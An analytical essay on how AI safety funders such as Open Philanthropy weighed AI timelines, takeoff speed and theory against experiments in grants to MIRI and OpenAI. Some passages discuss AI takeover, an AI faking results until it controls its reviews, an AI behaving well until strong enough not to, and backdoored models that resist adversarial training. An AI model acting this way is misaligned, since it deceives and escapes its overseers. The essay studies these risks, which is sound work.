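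He also doubted that the breakdown would teach researchers much. He thought an AI that would try to take over the US government is conceptually no different from one that tries to hack a company to earn a reward, because it is the same behaviour in a smarter system. If he is right, seeing the first few failures will make people more worried without showing them how to train an AI that doesn't behave this way.

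By then ARC was trying to explain why neural networks behave as they do and to use those explanations to predict how a network will behave in new situations. Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete. He thought its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considered exceptionally good for one organisation.

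He also gave a strong argument against his own project. He thought it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but that people would apply them badly and lose control anyway. More theory would do little to help in that case. A critic went further and said that companies were barely using any methods that had a chance of scaling, and that most of what they called alignment was ordinary reinforcement learning with better-chosen tasks.

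In the replies to Shlegeris's 2022 essay, a critic who had pointed out that research may need a year more than takeoff provides also gave a related defence of theory that applies however long takeoff lasts. If someone proved that no AI built with existing methods could be safe, so that the only way forward was a worldwide ban, people would be much better off having that proof now than in five years, and better off in five years than in ten. It would also be better to learn early which of several ways of building AI is safest, since people can favour that way only if they know about it long in advance.

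In the model, theory is worth 0.045 if theorists start only when a four-year takeoff begins, 0.09 if they start five years earlier, and 0.20 if they start 30 years earlier. A gradual takeoff doesn't remove this gain from starting early, but it makes experiments a better alternative, which the critic did not dispute.

### Is an early, slow takeoff the safest?

Shlegeris and Christiano took the date and speed of takeoff as given and asked what to work on. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, treated them as things that AI companies can influence. In a 2023 passage reproduced in the forum discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. He argued that a short timeline would make it easier for AI developers to coordinate. He also argued that it would probably make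 takeoff slower, because there would be less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers could put to use all at once after finding the right method. A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to solve the safety problem, and to adapt.

Experiments are worth most in this cell of the table, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes a strategy that fits it. OpenAI intended to release successively more powerful systems and learn from their use in a "tight feedback loop", to minimize situations with only one chance to get things right. OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

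The model measures the value of a grant made today, so it can't show that Altman's combination is the safest. An early date makes experiments on today's systems more useful without making the world safer. If AI comes late, those experiments lose their value, but people will run new ones on new systems and will have had more years to prepare.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), written by two people outside OpenAI, tried to state Altman's case as strongly as possible. It granted that a long timeline with a gradual takeoff would be better still, but argued that this probably isn't achievable because a gradual takeoff becomes less likely the longer people wait. Only a handful of companies, all Western, were then at the frontier, and most acknowledged the risk, so they could coordinate on slowing down more easily than a larger and more international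 group could later. Waiting would also allow computing power to accumulate, especially if governments temporarily banned large training runs.

They also needed to show that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Their reasons were that safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems, that governments usually regulate in response to past events, and that people learn to live with AI by using it. If so, it makes sense to reach takeoff some months earlier in exchange for a longer one.

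One commenter estimated that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, if better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as better chips do and the pause stops only the work on algorithms. On that estimate, the pause is a good idea unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the pause a bad idea. In the model, the answer also depends on how long takeoff would be without the pause. Taking three months off a one-year takeoff that starts in five years lowers the value of experiments from 0.31 to 0.25, but taking them off a four-year takeoff lowers it only from 0.57 to 0.56. The pause raises the value of theory by about 0.002 in both cases. Altman's trade is therefore most attractive to someone who fears a short takeoff.

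The argument about computing power drew the most objections. One reader of Altman's passage pointed out that companies still had plenty of room to spend more on computing, so if transformative AI came very soon, it would arrive during a large overhang. Others explained that Altman probably meant that if researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, someone could then build a superintelligence on a small cluster. The reader replied that such a halt is different from AI arriving in ten years because the research takes that long.

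Timelines and takeoff speed are correlated in two ways. Altman's claim is about what happens if companies speed up or slow down while the difficulty of AGI stays the same. But a funder who expects AGI sooner because it looks easier has reason to expect a faster takeoff, so she cannot use his reasoning to conclude that experiments will have years to produce useful results.

Even with the difficulty fixed, delaying AGI doesn't necessarily speed up takeoff. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then carried on where they had stopped, AGI would come 20 years later and takeoff would be exactly as fast as before. If instead a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. The effect on takeoff speed depends on which inputs keep accumulating while the others stand still, and a halt to research that leaves the chip factories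 running is a special case.

Readers also compared the claim with OpenAI's behaviour. One noted that Altman was later raising money to make more AI chips, which would add to the computing power he was worried about, and took this as a sign that the argument was a rationalisation. Another thought that releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder. But a third recalled that OpenAI had described delaying the release of GPT-4 to avoid speeding up competition. These comparisons are a reason not to assume that OpenAI acted consistently on its forecast, but they don't affect whether the argument is sound.

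One commenter who worried about AI tentatively preferred the opposite combination, a long timeline with a fast takeoff. He thought most of the danger came from failing to solve the technical problem in time and from competitors rushing out unsafe systems, and that a slow takeoff gives them longer to compete. Someone replied that a slow takeoff also produces visible accidents, which could persuade governments to act, and that slowing AI just before it becomes dangerous is worth much more than slowing it earlier.

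Altman has since said he was wrong about how quickly AI would disrupt the economy. In a 2026 interview reported by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, he recalled expecting much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. He said the economy has "so much inertia" because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. A gradual takeoff might look like this in its early years. This inertia also weakens the hope that releasing systems early gives society a head start in adapting, since people can have a system for years and change little.

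### How hard the problem is

Altman's case assumes that people can solve alignment in the time a slow takeoff provides. The two people who reconstructed his case said they understood this assumption least. One reader of their post imagined two worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if they hold back and zero if they push ahead. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and pushing ahead raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Pushing ahead is much better if the worlds are equally likely, and still better if the second has anything above about a 2% chance of being real. But the 50% is a guess about how hard alignment is, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

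MIRI's view is at the other extreme. Shlegeris says a crucial part of Yudkowsky's view, which he disagrees with, is that humanity would fail even with a ten-year pause and access to human-level AI that could help align superintelligence. A sympathiser of MIRI thought Yudkowsky would give noticeably better odds in that scenario but still bet on failure. One reason was that Yudkowsky doubts researchers would do what is needed to keep such an AI under control for ten years. The other was that people would have to solve a kind of "technical philosophy" that AI companies were not working towards.

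A ten-year pause of this kind is close to a very gradual takeoff. In the model, it would allow 20 rounds of testing, and on the original inputs the chance of missing the problem every time is less than one in a thousand. If someone still expects failure, takeoff speed can't be the reason. They must think that *p* is very low, that people won't be able to fix what they find, or that today's tools won't apply. In the soon and gradual case, theory would do as well as experiments only if *p* fell from 30% to 2%, or if *p* stayed at 30% and people could fix no more than about one in six of the problems they found.

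In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained how *p* could be high for ordinary problems and very low for the one that matters. Suppose an employee cares only about getting a good performance review, and the manager reviews each week's work at the end of the week. The employee may fake some numbers. The manager notices the following week, and from then on rewards only work that still looks good a month later. This stops the faking and would stop almost every failure of the same kind, because a clever employee knows that fraud usually comes to light. But the employee still cares only about the review, so the remaining danger is a fraud that the manager never discovers, or discovers only when the employee controls the reviews.

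Companies could train AI this way for years and successfully fix each problem they found, but every remaining problem would take longer to develop than any they had seen. Christiano thought it was unclear whether such a fraud would ever be possible, and that this might remain unclear until it was too late. Years of successful corrections would then be weak evidence about the final problem. Yet he was far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, guessing that failure to align AI made the future 10–20% worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that people succeed. Two people can therefore agree on how testing fails and disagree widely about how often it will.

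Believing that alignment is hard is not automatically a reason to fund theory either. If the missing theory needs ten times as much serial time, so that *S* is 200, its value in the soon and gradual case falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Someone who thinks that experiments will miss the problem *and* that theory will take generations has little reason to fund theory or experiments for an early takeoff, and a strong reason to try to delay it. The sympathiser reasoned this way. He gave a 60% chance that alignment requires slow, difficult philosophical work that people can only partly hand over to AI, and could not see how anyone could put it below 15%. He thought even 15% made an indefinite pause "basically necessary".

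Shlegeris answered that something can be well worth doing for humanity without being the best use of one person's effort. Governments will probably underestimate the risk and reject many measures that would be worth taking. If there is a 15% chance that people need a lot of serial time, someone with limited influence may do best to work on the other 85% of cases.

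## Open Philanthropy's and MIRI's stated reasons, 2015 to 2017

Funders with the same forecasts can make opposite decisions, so forecasts alone don't explain a grant. Funders' stated reasons are better evidence, and the most complete set concerns Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published its reasoning, many of the reviews behind it, and MIRI's replies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk assigned probabilities to his own views.

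In August 2015, Karnofsky's team published a first overview of AI risk. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. This counted against early work because other people might do it later anyway, much as Ord had argued in 2014. They called the speed of progress from subhuman to superhuman AI highly uncertain, and noted that chess programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

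Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had warned that an AI's abilities might change too quickly for trial and error. That is a premise of MIRI's case for theory, yet he and Amodei recommended research on machine learning. They wanted systems that learn what people value, know when they might be wrong, reach decisions people can understand and stay reliable in new settings. So the advisers preferred machine learning when Open Philanthropy's published timeline was fairly long and it had no firm view on takeoff. Karnofsky shortened his timeline during 2015, which may have strengthened this preference but probably didn't create it.

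### Five results and twelve reviewers

For the 2016 review, MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard it explained in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and the investigation's leader, Nick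 Beckstead.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's theory had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on the problem that Gödel's results create for software that must approve its own successors. They assumed that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and assuming more of these sets let the proofs cover more generations of successors. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One adviser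 found the paper about as promising as other safety research, while another thought it impressive but less promising than usual.

The reviewers were less impressed by two papers on logical uncertainty. In one, Garrabrant and colleagues gave a method whose probabilities respect logical relationships, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up to no more than 1. The method in the other paper learns from patterns. For example, after seeing enough digits of pi, it should assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 3 or 5.

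An adviser objected that the guarantee in the first paper covers only what a system will eventually conclude. The system could be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as more computing would later correct it, and such a system could be dangerous. An outside reviewer pointed out that the method's running time grows doubly exponentially. If a task of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion.

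Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so he read "doubly exponential" mainly as "computable", which he saw as progress. He agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. He was interested in the conflict between simple ways of respecting logic and simple ways of learning from patterns, and MIRI's work on that conflict had led to logical induction.

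MIRI also judged progress by a different standard. In a note written before the reviews, Yudkowsky said that work on AI safety mainly advances by making problems clear. His example was Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether people press its off switch. The proposal failed, but anyone who has seen it fail knows that the problem is unsolved. Yudkowsky expected the eventual solutions to be simple enough for a reviewer to think "Oh I could have thought of that", and took difficult mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

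This is a reasonable account of how a confused field advances, but it gives a funder little basis for judging progress. If success means simple results and complicated ones are a natural stage on the way, almost any paper is consistent with progress. Soares correctly predicted that the reviewers probably would not be impressed, but he would have made the same prediction if the work had been weak.

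### What the advisers' verdict depended on

Open Philanthropy reported a "strong consensus" among its advisers that MIRI's theory was "especially unlikely to be useful" if people developed transformative AI "within the next 20 years through deep-learning methods". This condition combines a date with a method, and the method matters more to whether the theory would apply. The theory would be relevant to AI that reasoned by explicit logic, though researchers might not finish it in time if that AI came in 15 years. If transformative AI came through deep learning in 40 years, they would have more time to finish the theory, but it might still not apply.

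The advisers' comments support this reading. One adviser, reviewing Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, expected AI to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helps. The adviser thought the paper would matter if AI turned out very different from its current path, but inferred from such a change in methods that "we're probably on a much longer timeline" and that the problem was less urgent.

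The adviser who reviewed the first paper on logical uncertainty listed ways it might prove relevant after all. AI might be radically different from deep learning or have almost unlimited computing power, or the adviser might have misunderstood the result. Takeoff might also be very fast, which would make any forethought extremely important, even though it is much easier to reason about a system that exists. The adviser therefore accepted that fast takeoff could make theory more important, but still rated the paper as at best equal to other safety research.

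The same adviser gave *Double Q-learning* as an example of better research. Ordinary *Q-learning* trains a system to estimate how good each action is, and the system learns from its highest estimate. If ten actions are all worth nothing and the estimates are slightly wrong, the highest estimate will usually be above zero, so the system becomes too optimistic. Double Q-learning reduces this error by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another, and it had already improved existing systems.

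Soares agreed that this was useful work, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they neglected. He also agreed that, by default, people probably would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He guessed that he and the advisers disagreed about how hard it is to align such a system without that understanding, and about whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

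Soares compared the change he had in mind to the shift from expert systems, which follow rules that people write down, to deep learning. That shift took decades, so a funder who expects AI soon has reason to doubt that MIRI could bring about another one in time, even if she agrees with Soares about how hard alignment is. This may be the strongest objection to his case from short timelines, but he didn't discuss it.

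### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It declined, mainly because of its doubts about the theory, and instead recommended $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It gave several reasons for giving anything:

- *Its own judgement might be wrong.* MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to assess the results. Christiano had thought about them for longest of the four advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic. If the theory was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to support it.
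- *MIRI could add researchers and variety.* It expected catastrophe more than most and was suited to finding out how standard methods could fail. It also wasn't drawing people away from places where they would do more good.
- *The work might improve.* MIRI's machine-learning agenda was new, and logical induction was still unpublished.
- *MIRI had already done good.* It had explained the alignment problem early, and had helped other researchers and organisations that Open Philanthropy valued.
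- *Practical reasons.* MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values and could use the money quickly. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.

None of these reasons concerns when AI will arrive or how fast it will take off. The grant was mostly a hedge against misjudging MIRI, combined with payment for its past contributions. A funder with any timeline could have accepted these reasons, although expecting AI soon would have made the hedge less attractive.

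Open Philanthropy also had reservations about MIRI that were unrelated to takeoff speed or timelines. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and it worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would show it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it.

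### Dewey's probabilities

Dewey explained his own view in a 2017 essay about highly reliable agent design, the core of MIRI's theory. He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He accepted that existing models of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that with some systems people would eventually lose the ability to intervene. He doubted that MIRI's theory would prevent this, and gave four rough figures:

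| Figure | What Dewey was estimating |
|---|---|
| 25% | The chance that the theory will apply to advanced AI |
| 20% | The chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research |
| 10% | The same chance, allowing for other alignment research |
| 75% | His confidence that other research, especially on learning from humans, is more promising |

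He treated the 10% figure as the one that should guide decisions. That figure is conditional on researchers making the theory highly mature. If the chance of that were 30%, for example, the chance that the theory would both mature and help would be 3%.

Dewey had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone fix the system or design a better one. He thought that if such descriptions were going to help with advanced AI, some should already be helping with existing AI, especially if the two are similar. A commenter offered a partial counterexample from ordinary software. When several processes use the same data, they can overwrite each other's changes or wait for each other forever. Programmers developed *temporal logic* to state requirements precisely, such as that any process requesting access will eventually get it. This helps them design the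 data sharing correctly without describing the whole program. MIRI's theory might help in the same way without describing a whole AI.

The figure fell from 25% to 20% because few AI researchers supported the theory. Dewey knew that a lack of support can be misleading. He thought MIRI had made very significant progress in philosophical decision theory, and he attributed the small number of philosophers who supported that work to social factors and poor communication. But philosophers he trusted had studied the work closely and praised it. He had no comparable reason to discount the AI researchers' lack of interest.

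His timeline enters his argument at one point, where he thought the theory was unlikely to apply "especially if advanced AI is reached soon", because AI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble today's. Much of his remaining confidence in the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will be very different from today's, and that the theory has a 60% chance of applying if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. If new evidence of an early arrival cuts the 30% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 15%. But if someone expects AI in ten years and still gives a 30% chance that it will be very different, the overall chance stays at 25%.

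Dewey preferred to train AI to reason as people do, by learning from human examples and feedback. A harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps, each of which people would approve. He also wanted systems to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Christiano strongly influenced this view. Dewey thought that if such an approach worked, MIRI's theory would add little.

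Here he relied on AI progress being gradual. If people lacked some fundamental understanding, he expected that some failures would reveal this before AI became extremely powerful, and that researchers who cared about alignment would then recognise the need for theory. He was fairly sure that some dangers would not appear early, such as an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. His argument therefore depended only on there being some informative failures and enough time to act on them. He never gave a probability for either, although the drop from 20% to 10% depends partly on them.

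One commenter thought a fast takeoff would favour MIRI's theory, because people would have one chance to get everything right. Dewey was not convinced. He preferred systems that accept correction, and worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would "actually expose us to more risk". He had argued in the essay that formal theory depends on researchers spotting every critical problem beforehand, while a system that learns how people reason can also learn their rules of thumb and habits of checking. On this view, a fast takeoff would also make mistakes in the theory harder to correct, so Dewey would probably still have preferred learning from humans if he had changed his mind about takeoff.

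Soares replied with a comparison to the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed small, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later, because programs that misjudge where the text ends can read or overwrite other data. Soares thought some early choices in AI design would similarly make a system extremely hard to align.

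Soares didn't expect this kind of flaw to lead straight to disaster. He thought a careful team would more likely find that its AI did not work, or would easily see that it was misaligned but be unable to correct it "in any reasonable amount of time". This partly answers Dewey's argument about early failures, because a visible failure helps only if people can repair it before someone else deploys a dangerous system. Dewey's argument therefore requires that problems appear early and can be fixed quickly, while Soares assumes that researchers can finish a theory if they start early enough.

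Dewey was excited to support at least some of MIRI's theory. Few others would fund it, and MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas other technical safety work usually also needed a lot of staff time. But he expected most of the value of his grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and MIRI's theory attracted few such people. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the theory had promise, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

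### Were the advisers the right judges?

Another commenter on Dewey's essay objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. MIRI (2016) mentioned in its grant announcement that the four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other researchers. The advisers were judging a rival to their own research programme. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have asked comparable critics to examine its later grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei both worked by then.

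Someone replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better. The commenter responded by listing people who posted on MIRI's research forum, several of whom had not worked for MIRI at the time of the review.

Dewey argued that the advisers' views mostly reflected technical knowledge. He had talked with them at length and thought they were among the best-qualified outsiders. The reviewers had generally described MIRI's aims thoughtfully and had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which he took as evidence that they were not simply prejudiced. He was only moderately confident that technical knowledge explained the views of the outside reviewers, whom he knew less well.

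The objection is stronger for some of the advisers' judgements than for others. Experts in deep learning are well placed to judge whether a theory fits neural networks, but less obviously so to judge whether neural networks will lead to transformative AI, since people usually enter a field because they expect a lot from it. Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei had also helped Karnofsky arrive at his timeline, so their verdict on MIRI's theory was not independent of the forecast that transformative AI might come soon through deep learning.

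Karnofsky had just written, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), that no established field had the relevant expertise on AI risk. This supports the view that MIRI needed more sympathetic readers, but it is also a reason for caution about MIRI's researchers, who were no more independent in judging their own theory than the advisers were.

### The renewal of MIRI's grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth two years later, but it increased its support after one year. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, with Beckstead again the investigator, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had declined to give.

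Open Philanthropy explained that two things had changed since 2016. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, whereas in 2016 it had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an unusually strong endorsement.

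Taken together, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it now had a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety research. The new review assessed the quality of the research, and nothing in Open Philanthropy's explanation suggests that its timeline had lengthened or that it now expected a faster takeoff. One favourable judgement and a fuller list of grants were apparently enough for it to more than double its annual funding for MIRI.

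This also shows that a background in machine learning did not determine what someone thought of MIRI's theory. But one reviewer liking one result is weak evidence for a whole agenda, and the review leaves open the advisers' concern that the theory would probably not apply to deep learning. There were now stronger reasons to think MIRI's theory might be valuable, but there was still the same reason to expect it to fail if AI came soon.

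### The OpenAI grant

Earlier in 2017, Open Philanthropy had granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit doing research at the forefront of AI. This was eight times as much per year as MIRI would receive under its renewed grant. By Benjamin Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), it was also more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

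Open Philanthropy (2017) gave a short timeline as one of its reasons. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, AI risk would be disproportionately important as a cause and OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important too. OpenAI would then have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

Here the short timeline is a reason to seek influence over an organisation that builds AI, which is different from a reason to fund experiments. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. The grant was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance AI. Karnofsky intended to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

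Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It therefore expected more from a close relationship with OpenAI, which would let it respond to many situations, than from any particular line of research. This reasoning counts against funding a 30-year theory project, but also against funding an experiment chosen to suit one expected kind of AI. Open Philanthropy also hoped that OpenAI would make safety research more respectable, offer careers in it and introduce the funder to leading researchers.

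Open Philanthropy had used anonymous outside reviewers to assess MIRI, but it had closer ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy had discussed the OpenAI grant with other safety organisations and AI companies, but it published no reviews comparable to those of MIRI. These ties are a reason to give less weight to Open Philanthropy's confidence that a partnership was the right response to a short timeline, though they do not refute the argument about timelines.

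### The reasons sorted

The table includes the reasons Open Philanthropy, its advisers, Dewey and Soares gave for and against MIRI's theory, and the reasons for the OpenAI grant. Dewey gave his own reasons, which Open Philanthropy did not always share.

| Kind of reason | For funding MIRI | Against funding MIRI | For funding OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | None | Theory is least likely to help if AI comes within 20 years through deep learning (advisers); AI that comes soon will be more like today's (Dewey) | AI risk will matter more, and OpenAI probably will too, if AI comes within 20 years |
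| Takeoff speed | A very fast takeoff makes forethought more valuable (one adviser) | Some informative failures will probably come early (Dewey) | None |
| Paradigm continuity | Advanced AI may not resemble today's (Dewey); basic research may change which kind comes first (Soares) | The theory is hard to relate to existing systems (Dewey) | None |
| Quality of output | A very positive review of logical induction (2017 renewal); MIRI's record of thinking about AI risk (Dewey) | Limited progress (2016 review); few strong advocates (Dewey) | OpenAI does leading research and employs top researchers |
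| Field-building | More researchers and more varied approaches (2016 review) | MIRI puts some researchers off (2016 review); the theory attracts few (Dewey) | Careers, legitimacy and contacts |
| Neglectedness | Other funders and researchers are unlikely to support it (2016 review, Dewey, Soares) | None | None |
| Other | Alignment is very hard without principled understanding (Soares); past contributions, shared values and readiness to use the money; less risk of seeming to over-endorse MIRI (2017 renewal) | Learning from humans looks more promising (Dewey) | A board seat, shared values and flexibility |

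The arguments against MIRI that involve timelines also depend on a belief about how AI will be built. A reader who expected AI by 2036 but thought it would need a new approach could reject both arguments. Timelines play a different role in the reasons for funding OpenAI, because the date AI arrives affects which organisations will matter.

Takeoff speed had little visible influence on the grants. One adviser and Dewey drew opposite conclusions about how it affects the value of theory, but Open Philanthropy didn't mention it when explaining the size of any of the three grants. Its staff may still have relied on a view about takeoff speed without saying so. Someone who expected takeoff to last a week would have had little reason to count on early failures, or on a board seat that lets a funder respond to events as they happen.

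## How funders' reasons and grants have moved since 2018

Funding for foundational theory at first grew as forecasts of transformative AI moved closer, though it should have shrunk if short timelines make such theory a worse investment. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, according to the online chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was MIRI's largest grant up to then, and about three times as much per year as the 2017 renewal.

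Open Philanthropy's forecasters did not yet expect AI soon. Cotra's report of the same year gave a median date of 2053. A funder who believed that date could hope that a 30-year theory would be ready in time. The size of the grant doesn't show whether anyone at Open Philanthropy reasoned this way, because the favourable review of logical induction or a larger budget would explain the size equally well.

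### A forecast that includes an assumption

Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI that could do the hardest and most valuable work people do. She then estimated when a leading company or government could afford it, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. For example, if the training needs a million times more effective compute than the largest run so far, and effective compute grows tenfold every two years, it would become affordable in twelve years.

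In Cotra's calculation, new ideas only reduce the computing power needed for training and don't lead to a different kind of AI. She gave some probability to no amount being enough to build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020, but her dates come from the cases where some amount is enough. So a funder who adopted her timeline also adopted much of the view that the first transformative systems would resemble existing ones. In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast earlier, which favoured experiments because it left less time to finish a theory or to replace neural networks.

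Open Philanthropy included the report and the revision in a 2024 list of its staff's main writings on AI. It warned that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its staff often disagreed, so Cotra's median is a poor guide to what the people who made any particular grant believed. The list also put Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds under the heading "AI timelines", though takeoff speeds and timelines are different forecasts.

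Cotra argued in 2021 for research on aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, which already outperform people at particular tasks. Later that year Beckstead, who had led both investigations of MIRI, and his colleague Asya Bergal invited proposals for alignment work on deep learning in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. Steinhardt, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, wrote the part on measuring and forecasting risks. Anyone could apply, from a university, a company or neither, for up to $1 million over two years. That is $500,000 a year, about an eighth of MIRI's annual grant, though Open Philanthropy might invite the best applicants to apply for more.

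Restricting the call to deep learning was a bet that transformative AI would still consist of neural networks. Someone who expected it to arrive in 2050 could have made the same bet.

### MIRI turns to governance

MIRI began exploring new research directions in 2017, and in 2018 it announced it would keep most of its research private by default. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI wanted to prevent misuse of sensitive results. A person could share that concern without a view on takeoff speed or timelines, though it would be greater for someone who thought published results could bring advanced AI closer. Under the policy, outsiders could no longer examine MIRI's main work as reviewers had in 2016.

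Some theory still came out. In 2018 MIRI's researchers published *Embedded Agency*, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Soares had hoped to have a theory of such agents by 2020. In 2021 Garrabrant introduced a new way to infer causes from data.

In 2022 MIRI paused its public communications to concentrate on research, and Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. In 2023 he publicly called for a halt to advanced AI development, and Malo Bourgon took over running MIRI from Soares, who became its president. In 2024 MIRI set up a team to do technical research on AI governance.

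Funders may have turned to governance partly because of Yudkowsky's view that people have too little time and too few retries to solve alignment, whether or not takeoff is fast. To someone who holds this view, neither 30 years of theory nor three years of experiments looks promising, but governance might give both more time.

The chronology suggests a second reason for MIRI to talk to policymakers. Large language models such as ChatGPT spread quickly from late 2022 and made the public and governments more aware of AI, so talking to policymakers became more worthwhile. MIRI could have had this reason even if its forecasts had stayed the same. It is hard to separate from a change in forecasts, though, because the models that got governments' attention also convinced many people that powerful AI was close. Open Philanthropy saw the same models and funded more experiments on them.

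### Failures made on purpose

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The staff wrote that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that progress that year would require only the steady improvement of the previous few years, not spectacular breakthroughs. The request combined a short timeline with paradigm continuity, as Cotra's forecast had.

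They listed 21 research areas, marked their favourites, and warned that proposals in three areas would face a high bar. Sorting the areas by method gives a rough picture of what they wanted:

| Kind of work | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, testing or inspecting models | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Theory, conceptual work and wholly new approaches | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In several of the favourites, researchers create failures on purpose. In a *backdoor* experiment, one team secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever it meets a particular trigger, and another tries to detect or remove the behaviour. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the call, compares this to a challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It cites work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who found that adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model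 misbehave and training it not to) failed to remove such backdoors and sometimes made them worse. Other teams then found better ways to detect the backdoors, and Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to fund more of this back-and-forth.

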